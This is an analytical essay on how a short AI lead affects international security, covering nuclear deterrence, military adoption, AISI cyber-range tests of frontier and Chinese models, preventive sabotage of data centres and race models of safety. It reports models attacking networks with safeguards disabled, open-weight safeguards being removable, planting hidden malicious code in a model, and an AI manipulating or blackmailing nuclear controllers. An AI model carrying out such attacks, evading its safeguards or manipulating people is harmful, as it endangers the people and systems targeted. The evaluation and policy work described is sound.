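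The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by hiding weapons, building decoys and choosing its movements at random. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence could not predict the route, because it would lack the information needed to predict the toss. Missile defence faces similar problems, since the other side can use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon's example of the last option is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has developed partly because it worries about American missile defences.

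Finally, a state needs factories and organisations to turn a brilliant idea into a weapon. If AGI designed an excellent drone swarm, people would still have to build production lines, train units and decide who commands them. Fearon expects conflicts over these decisions because people have different interests and keep information to themselves, and greater intelligence does not fix either problem.

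### Where Fearon's argument is weaker

Fearon objects that if people may credit AGI with any ability that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and no useful policy. This is a fair objection to careless speculation, but it does not show that the abilities are impossible. His firmest limits, such as the speed of light and the unpredictability of coin tosses, are no guide to how well a superintelligence could track submarines. He also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. Elsewhere his argument is that he cannot see how AGI would succeed, which is less reassuring the further AI surpasses human understanding. Still, a government that relied on a superintelligence's plan would be risking its own cities on an untested attack.

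Fearon's point about factories applies to the defender too. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, and Russia was still testing Poseidon in 2025. If software alone made American forces much better at finding Chinese launchers within a few months, China might need years to build enough new launchers to restore confidence in its deterrent. It could take some precautions sooner, such as moving launchers more often or isolating networks, but putting forces on higher alert raises the risk of accidents. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could be dangerous as well as expensive.

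Governments also act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection. A leader who believes the country's nuclear weapons will be useless next year may take desperate measures even if Fearon is right. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Governments may therefore need both to make sure their weapons would survive and to convince their rivals that they would.

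Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, AI could help a state against a non-nuclear opponent, or in a dispute over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He compares this to Azerbaijan's use of drones in its conquest of Nagorno-Karabakh. He worries, for example, about a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins with AI helping to disable American forces in the region. On the whole, though, he expects better surveillance and targeting to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

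Fearon is mainly concerned with invasion and coercion, but states also need money, industry and good information. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, covers AI's effects on deterrence and the use of force, but also on the resources behind national power and on governments' ability to understand and adapt to events. A lead could be valuable in these last two areas without letting a state conquer anyone, though most of the benefits would probably build up over years.

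### Months for a model, years for an army

Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. He does not measure this, but some recent American programmes for autonomous weapons have been slow. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had received hundreds of them. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose two companies to build uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters. Both designs had flown by the end of October 2025, but the Air Force did not expect them to be ready for combat until late in the decade.

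Armed forces can obtain software much faster. NATO bought the Maven Smart System in early 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. The system uses AI to help commanders analyse intelligence and plan operations. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. But putting software to effective use takes longer than buying it. The Pentagon started the project behind Maven in 2017, and using a chatbot to summarise reports does not change how an army fights.

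If the leader needs three years to put a model to military use, a rival that needs 20 per cent less time saves about seven months, which cancels a seven-month lead in models. If the leader needs only a month, the same 20 per cent saves the rival six days, and nearly all of the lead remains. A short lead is therefore most useful where a state can use a new model almost immediately.

### What AI can do in cyber operations

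A better model comes closest to giving a state usable power over another in cyber operations, because the model can do much of the work itself and the state can run many copies at once. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, models in 2023 could complete only cyber tasks meant for people with less than a year of experience. In 2025, they began completing tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

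AISI also builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can attack them without help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately included a way in.

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not expected any public model to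 pass in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

On this test, about two months separated GPT-5.6 Sol (July), which always failed, from GPT-6 Astra (September), which always succeeded. A lead that looks small on a general index can therefore make a large difference in a particular task. The newer models were also cheap to run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

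The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". More money, better supporting software or human guidance might improve a model's performance. But the test was also easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was also much smaller than most companies' and did not use cloud services. The result is strong evidence that these models can solve unfamiliar security problems by themselves, but much weaker evidence about whether they could defeat an alert security team.

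Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided, but he cautions that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. A government's military and nuclear networks are even harder targets. The results make the cyber half of Mitre's scenario more plausible, but they are far from showing that one state could disable all of another's cyber forces at once.

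### How far behind China is in cyber skills

In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with earlier American ones. It put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

| Chinese model | Test | American model with similar results | Lag |
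|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 70 separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | none given; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The last row falls outside AISI's headline range. DeepSeek's model did worse than an American model seven months older, which was not at the frontier in cyber skills even when new. AISI has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence. It also probably underestimated both Chinese models slightly, since it did not adjust its set-up to get their best performance.

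Barry's later comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a similar lag. On Epoch AI's separate index of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. These lags are close to those for AI models in general, so American developers do not seem to have an unusually long lead in cyber skills.

The lag also depends on whether one successful attack is enough. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The best American model succeeded in seven of ten. If those rates are accurate, an attacker using Kimi K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and one using the American model would need two. On a defended network, the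 extra failures could also alert the security team.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models achieved the most serious kind of result in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

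A test by an Israeli security company, A Security, suggests by contrast that a trailing state may lose little by using its own models to find flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in medium-sized web applications built for the test. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent, and four other American models did no better. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93 and 86 per cent is one flaw. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the test included no Anthropic models, and finding flaws in a web application is a narrower task than carrying out a long attack on a network.

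### Limiting access to the strongest models

American companies try to keep the most dangerous cyber skills from people who would misuse them. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its framework, and adds safeguards to the public versions. In the joint British and American test, by contrast, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Even strong safeguards would have limited value in an open-weight model, because users can remove them and the developer cannot recall the copies.

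These restrictions keep a capability from the public but not necessarily from the developer's own government. AISI and CAISI tested American models with their safeguards off. If American intelligence agencies can also use the models without safeguards, the United States may have a larger cyber lead than comparisons of public products suggest. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether the agencies have this access, and a rival government may assume they do.

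The advantage will probably be short. Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber skills like Astra's to appear during 2027, based on AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to six months behind. AISI is more cautious, because the Chinese models it tested had matched only American models released before the large improvements of April 2026. If the usual lag holds, many governments and criminals will have such a model soon after China does, and it will no longer give either large power an advantage over the other.

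### Whether a head start helps attackers or defenders

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. Companies with access to the best models can find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have equally good models. Although an attacker needs only one working flaw, a repair protects everyone who installs it.

The value of this time depends on how quickly organisations make repairs. Suppose a new model reveals many flaws, and organisations repair 20 per cent of the remaining ones each month. After four months, 41 per cent are left, and after seven months, 21 per cent. If they repair 40 per cent each month, only 13 per cent are left after four months. Doubling the repair rate therefore helps more than extending the head start from four months to seven. Haigh advises organisations to fix exposed systems within hours, not days.

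British officials expect attackers to benefit first. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects attacks to rise because AI can now find old weaknesses on a huge scale, not because of new kinds of attack. The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* reports that his colleague Ollie Whitehouse predicts "quite a painful correction" for organisations that cannot use AI to defend themselves, before the situation becomes much better overall. This forecast is not a research finding, but it makes sense if most of the danger comes from a backlog of old flaws that organisations can eventually clear. Defenders would gain less if AI-written software kept adding new flaws.

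Some governments are already trying to use the time. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* reports that Britain announced £60 million for the first phase of a National Cyber Shield. The National Cyber Security Centre wants AI agents to search for weaknesses in British systems and respond to attacks as they happen. LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good* covers a lecture in which Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the spy agency GCHQ, urged companies to improve their defences and spoke of a "narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead. A fading lead can therefore create pressure to defend as well as to attack.

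American and Chinese organisations use much of the same software, which makes it hard for the leading state to attack the other while protecting itself. If the United States reports a flaw to the software's makers, they can repair it for Chinese users too. If it keeps the flaw secret for an attack, American companies remain exposed, and China may find the same flaw a few months later. The United States could lose a great deal this way because it has a large digital economy.

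Cyber power also depends on years of spying, trained staff and knowledge of the target, which can matter more than having the latest model. In November 2026 Horne named China as the state best placed to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Chinese models were months behind at the time, though Horne was comparing Britain's adversaries, not China with the United States.

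A state would also find it hard to turn a cyber advantage into a lasting gain. It may have to reveal some of its capabilities to make a threat believable, and the rival can then look for the weakness and repair it. Disabled networks usually come back. Stolen designs remain useful for longer, but stealing them does not force a rival to give anything up. Fearon sees more danger in combining a cyberattack with a conventional one. A state that could disable its opponent's military communications while protecting its own might take territory before the opponent recovered. He thinks similar cyber skills on both sides might slightly favor peace, since neither side could be sure that its own weapons and communications would work.

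## What a trailing state might do to stop the leader

A state that expects its rival to pull permanently ahead in AI may try to stop the rival first. It could hack the rival's data centres, sabotage their power supply or bomb them. States have attacked nuclear programmes for this reason, but there is no clear case yet of a state attacking another country's AI programme to slow it down. Debate about such attacks therefore rests mostly on theory and on comparisons with nuclear weapons.

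### When the temptation would be greatest

In their 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine which factors make preventive war more or less likely and how they apply to AGI. They conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth, decisive military gains and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

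These expectations rule out the usual ways of living with a stronger rival. A trailing state could tolerate a rival with better weapons if it could afford defences, but not if the rival's economy grew so fast that the rival could outspend any defence. It could tolerate a much richer rival if the wealth did not turn into weapons that could defeat it. It could also tolerate a period of weakness if it expected to catch up, as Chinese AI companies have repeatedly done since 2023.

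A rough rule combines these expectations with the risks of attacking. Let p be the chance that the trailing state loses its independence if it does nothing, s the share of that danger that an attack would remove, and w the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If the state considers nuclear war exactly as bad as losing its independence, it gains from attacking only if

p × s > w.

Suppose p is 30 per cent, s is one half and w is 10 per cent. An attack reduces one danger by 15 percentage points and increases the other by 10, so the state attacks. If the state instead estimates p at 10 per cent, an attack reduces the first danger by only 5 points, so the state waits. The state's estimate of p rises if it expects explosive growth, decisive military gains or a lasting lead. The values of s and w depend on how easily an attacker could damage the rival's AI programme and how the rival would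 respond.

So far, AI does not clearly meet the three conditions. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, armed forces take years to adopt new systems, and Fearon gives good reasons to think that nuclear deterrence would survive. But leaders' expectations can change faster than armed forces do. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the world may make an attack more likely, but saying little will leave them unprepared.

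People who argue for racing face a similar problem. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to stop the United States by force. An American official can avoid this conclusion only by supposing that China doesn't expect superintelligence to be decisive or couldn't act on that belief.

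### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of such attacks could prevent a race for dominance. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They have reason to, because the state could dominate them if it controlled a superintelligence and endanger everyone if it lost control of one. The threat of sabotage deters the leader from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will behave this way by default and recommend strengthening the arrangement.

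Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists what China might do to an American project (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), from the mildest action to the most extreme:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- covert sabotage, such as paying American criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies
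- strikes with small nuclear weapons
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continental United States

He thinks the later items are much less likely than the earlier ones. He also breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Chance that this claim and those above it all hold |
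|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to end Communist Party rule or China's status as a great power | 70% | 70% |
| China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | 25% |

The last figure is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will describe events correctly. His numbers also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down, the outcome that could lead to a major war. These are one researcher's guesses, and shifting every estimate down or up by ten percentage points would move the final figure to 15 or 39 per cent respectively.

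### What the threat depends on

China could make such a threat only if it knew roughly how far the American project had got. Delaney expects it to know, because American companies probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report warning that weak security in existing data centres could doom an American superintelligence project from the start. But stealing a company's test results is easier than working out what they mean for the balance of power. Delaney also says that influential people in China seem more doubtful than influential Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might realise the danger too late.

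The rival's options also depend on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, so the rival would have nothing to prevent. If it improves very quickly, the rival may not have time to respond. Delaney thinks China would probably notice a transition that took months or years. In the fastest of Burtsev's simulations, the step from AGI to superintelligence took about five months. Within that time, China would have to detect what was happening, agree on what it meant and carry out an attack.

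A threat also works better if the other side knows what will trigger it. The RAND researcher Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious threshold, because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and sooner in some fields than in others. A leader could exploit this by expanding its data centres a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Mazarr fears that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and that a misreading could start a conflict.

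Delaney reports two answers to this. The first is that vague threats can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot. The second is that China would start with cyberattacks, so its early actions would show the United States where the limits lay and leave time to negotiate. The second answer is better, because the drone case differs from the AI case in two ways. Everyone can see when an aircraft has crossed a border, and a mistake means losing one aircraft. A state that misjudges a rival's secret AI project could bomb a country that posed no immediate threat to it.

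Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop the leader for long. Developers might move their work into hardened underground sites or train one model across many data centres. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney, by contrast, reports the view that computing power is now concentrated enough to be fairly easy to damage. These claims may concern different aims. An attacker might need to damage only a few very large sites to delay the next frontier model, but it would have to hit far more to shut down a country's whole AI industry.

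Delaying American progress could be enough for China to catch up. Its best models recently trailed American ones by six to seven months, so an attack that stopped American progress for six months would bring the two countries almost level if Chinese developers kept working normally. The United States would have an obvious reason to disrupt their work. Delaney expects China to accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown, because otherwise its attacks would look like an attempt to win the race.

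An attacker could also corrupt an American model with hidden malicious code, or just claim to have done so. Either might make the American armed forces afraid to rely on the model. Retaliating would be much harder than after a missile strike, since the United States might never learn whether the claim was true.

Mazarr's most basic objection is that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic it is based on. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had to strike early. Under MAIM, a rival must strike before the leader's project succeeds, because a superintelligence might be able to block any later attack.

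MAIM also gives governments reasons to leave their data centres exposed. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that rivals could sabotage them with less loss of life, and should avoid the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what is happening inside. But if China can spy on a data centre, it can also steal a model from it, and criminals might get in as well.

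### Whether one nuclear power would attack another

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would go to war over the other's AI. Superintelligence remains theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government risking an attack on a nuclear-armed rival by bombing it over something that looks as harmless as running computers.

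But Rendall and colleagues allow for exceptions. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's best AI systems were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. The Cuban case supports them only partly. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and he chose a naval blockade over an immediate attack.

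Their other exception is a war that starts over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race could make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Delaney adds that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American data centres would seem much less extraordinary, because it would widen a war that had already begun.

A trailing state could also react without attacking anyone. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state losing ground might hand more of its nuclear launch decisions to machines, so that it could retaliate even if an enemy killed its leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, known as the "dead hand". Such a system might make the leading state less tempted to strike first, but a technical fault could have terrible consequences.

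### A proposal to attack and an attack in the Gulf

The United States is ahead of China, but some Americans are thinking about what to do if that changes. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* says that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has suggested bombing the data centers. The source is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

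The published summary is milder than the headline. Stokes recommends that the government run an exercise to work out under what circumstances, and how, it would act against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. None of his nine recommendations is to carry out a bombing. In passages quoted by TechRadar, however, Stokes discusses attacks as options for a trailing state. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous choice.

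Like Mitre, Stokes doubts that the first country with AGI would automatically dominate. This weakens the case for attacking early. If turning AGI into power takes years, a government can wait to see whether its rival's AGI is dangerous and respond with defences or systems of its own.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, shows how such discussions may look from China. It calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warns that ideas from CNAS could become American policy, since one of CNAS's founders later worked in the White House. Both TechRadar and Global Times treated Stokes's discussion of strikes as a call for them, and Chinese leaders could read it the same way, though a newspaper commentary is not evidence of what those leaders plan to do.

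Data centres have already come under military attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third commercial data centre, in Bahrain, was also hit, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). The title is overstated, because an attack does not make its target lawful. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars call data centres "key terrain" that commanders must learn to defend, in a Modern War Institute at West Point article quoted by ThreatBeat.

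The attacks show that a government at war will target an American company's data centres, and that fairly cheap drones can reach them. But they are weak evidence about preventive attacks on AI, because Iran was already in conflict with the United States and there is no sign that it was trying to delay the next American model. Iran also hit buildings in neighbouring countries, whereas China would have to attack the American mainland, thousands of kilometres away, and risk nuclear retaliation.

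### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to discourage an attack on a country's AI programme. *Denial* makes an attack less likely to succeed, for example by hardening or hiding data centres. *Punishment* threatens retaliation. *Reassurance* makes peace more attractive, for example by being open about AI projects or agreeing to share technology. In the rule p × s > w, denial lowers s, punishment raises w and reassurance lowers p. The table applies each method to the earlier example.

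| | Danger if the state does nothing (p) | Share an attack removes (s) | Danger removed (p × s) | Added risk of nuclear war (w) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 30% | 50% | 15% | 10% | attacks |
| Denial | 30% | 20% | 6% | 10% | waits |
| Punishment | 30% | 50% | 15% | 20% | waits |
| Reassurance | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 10% | waits |

Any of the three could work in theory, but each fails in different circumstances. Punishment is weakest against the attacks that seem most likely. After a cyberattack, a fire or the murder of a researcher, the victim might not be sure whom to punish, whereas everyone would know who had fired a missile. A threat of nuclear war over a damaged power line would also not be believable.

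Denial works even if nobody knows who the attacker is. But a country that moves its AI work underground may look as if it is preparing to race ahead in secret, which would raise p for its rival. Hardening also takes years, so a rival considering an attack would have a reason to attack before the hardening was finished.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rely mainly on denial but apply it more widely. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The aim is to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster and with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The strategy is useful to whichever country is behind, because a state that can withstand a rival's new weapons has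 less to fear from them, so p falls without any promise from the rival. However, it assumes that defences can keep up with AI, and recent military programmes suggest that building them may take years.

Mazarr proposes that, in addition to building resilience, the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

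In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such promises believable. They want it to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it easily could. In their reply to critics of MAIM, however, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately.

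A leading state may struggle to convince its rivals that it will keep its promises. A government can *tie its hands* by making a promise in public, so that it would lose its reputation by breaking it, but a decisive advantage might be worth far more than a reputation. Even a large sum of money held as a guarantee might seem trivial after years of explosive growth. A sincere promise could also fail because political leaders get replaced, and the current ones may change their minds once they have overwhelming power.

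Stronger measures would limit what the United States could do. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern their models' behaviour. Delaney describes a version in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a successor without that rule. China would have to verify that the rule was in place and worked. The United States might also refuse to give up so much control.

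The U.S. government would also have to make promises about technology it does not own. Patell and Guest recall that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as evidence of American state power. The government's promises might therefore not reassure China unless they covered companies as well.

Yet even a promise that China only partly trusted could be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. If an attack would halve that risk but add a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, China gains slightly from attacking, because it removes 6.25 percentage points of risk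 and adds 5. A promise that lowered the last of the three chances from 50 to 25 per cent would reverse the decision, because an attack would then remove only about 3 points.

The promise may not have to last forever either. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might expect an American advantage to be temporary. If China expected to match the American system within seven months, the United States would need to show restraint only until then, and would know that China could soon punish a breach. If the advantage were permanent, nobody could enforce the promise. Restraint is therefore easiest to promise when a lead is short, which is also when the trailing state has the least reason to attack.

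## How the size of a lead affects risk-taking in development

A short lead may make an attack on the leader less likely, but it can also make the leader less careful. Testing a model, securing it against theft and checking that people can control it all take time, and a leader has little time for them when a rival is close behind. Researchers have studied this trade-off with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

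### Safety and speed between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

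A team values building a safe AI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team building a safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly what winning would be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

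s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. If dropping every precaution would let a team finish 12 months sooner, a six-month lead is a Δ of 0.5.

| Lead | Risk of disaster at full hostility (e = 1) | Risk at half hostility (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
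| 7 months | 42% | 0% |
| 9 months | 25% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

If full precautions took 24 months instead of 12, a seven-month lead would leave a risk of 71 per cent at full hostility. The percentages are high because, in the model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The model still shows that whether a lead is long enough depends on how long precautions take and how much the leader fears losing.

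It also matters whether the teams are states or companies. If they are companies, the relevant gap is between the top two, which may both be American. In that case, an American lead of seven months over China would not make the leading company any more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the average gap is µ/3, so the average risk is 1 − µ/(3e) for µ up to e. The table gives the risks for µ = 1, where the largest possible difference in capability has the same effect as dropping every precaution.

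| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. Risk also rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a middling level of safety. Adding teams makes the race slightly safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks.

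### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two states a simpler choice. Each can race towards superintelligence or pause, and the result depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap Δ between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 (coming second is just as good) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
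- the cost C of losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1
- the uncertainty σ, which determines how often the less capable state wins

The main difference from the older model is that losing control can be much worse than losing the race. With W = 1, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a loss of control is worth −C.

Four outcomes are possible. Both states may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The states may also have a trust problem, in which each would pause if it expected the other to pause, and race otherwise. The table shows which values of C lead to each outcome under the paper's equations when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

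| Gap (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Trust problem | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

A larger gap between two states does not consistently make the race safer or more dangerous. If C is 2, equal states have a trust problem, states with a gap of 0.1 both race, and at a gap of 0.2 the leader pauses while the laggard races. If C is 5, equal states again have a trust problem, but both pause at every gap above zero in the table.

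A leader that is far ahead will probably win even if it pauses, so it gains little by racing. The laggard will almost certainly lose unless it takes the risk of racing. In this model, racing has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of capability, so it can offset a gap of that size. But a laggard that races alone usually loses, and its recklessness causes harm only if it wins. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 15 per cent if both race, but about 6 per cent if only the laggard races at a gap of 0.2, and about 3 per cent at a gap of 0.3.

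The 15 per cent figure is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one of these surveys, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The surveys covered AI in general, not the added risk when governments race.

The assumption also means that the same number sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gives. For two equal states, C must be above 8.9 before both are sure to pause. If the risk from racing were only 5 per cent, that threshold would drop to 5.2, and if the risk were 30 per cent, it would rise to about 21. Oddly, more dangerous racing makes a pause harder to guarantee, but only because the model also makes it faster. A version with separate numbers for risk and speed might give quite different results.

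The other two quantities have more intuitive effects. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for equal states falls from 8.9 to 5.9. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the threshold falls to 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

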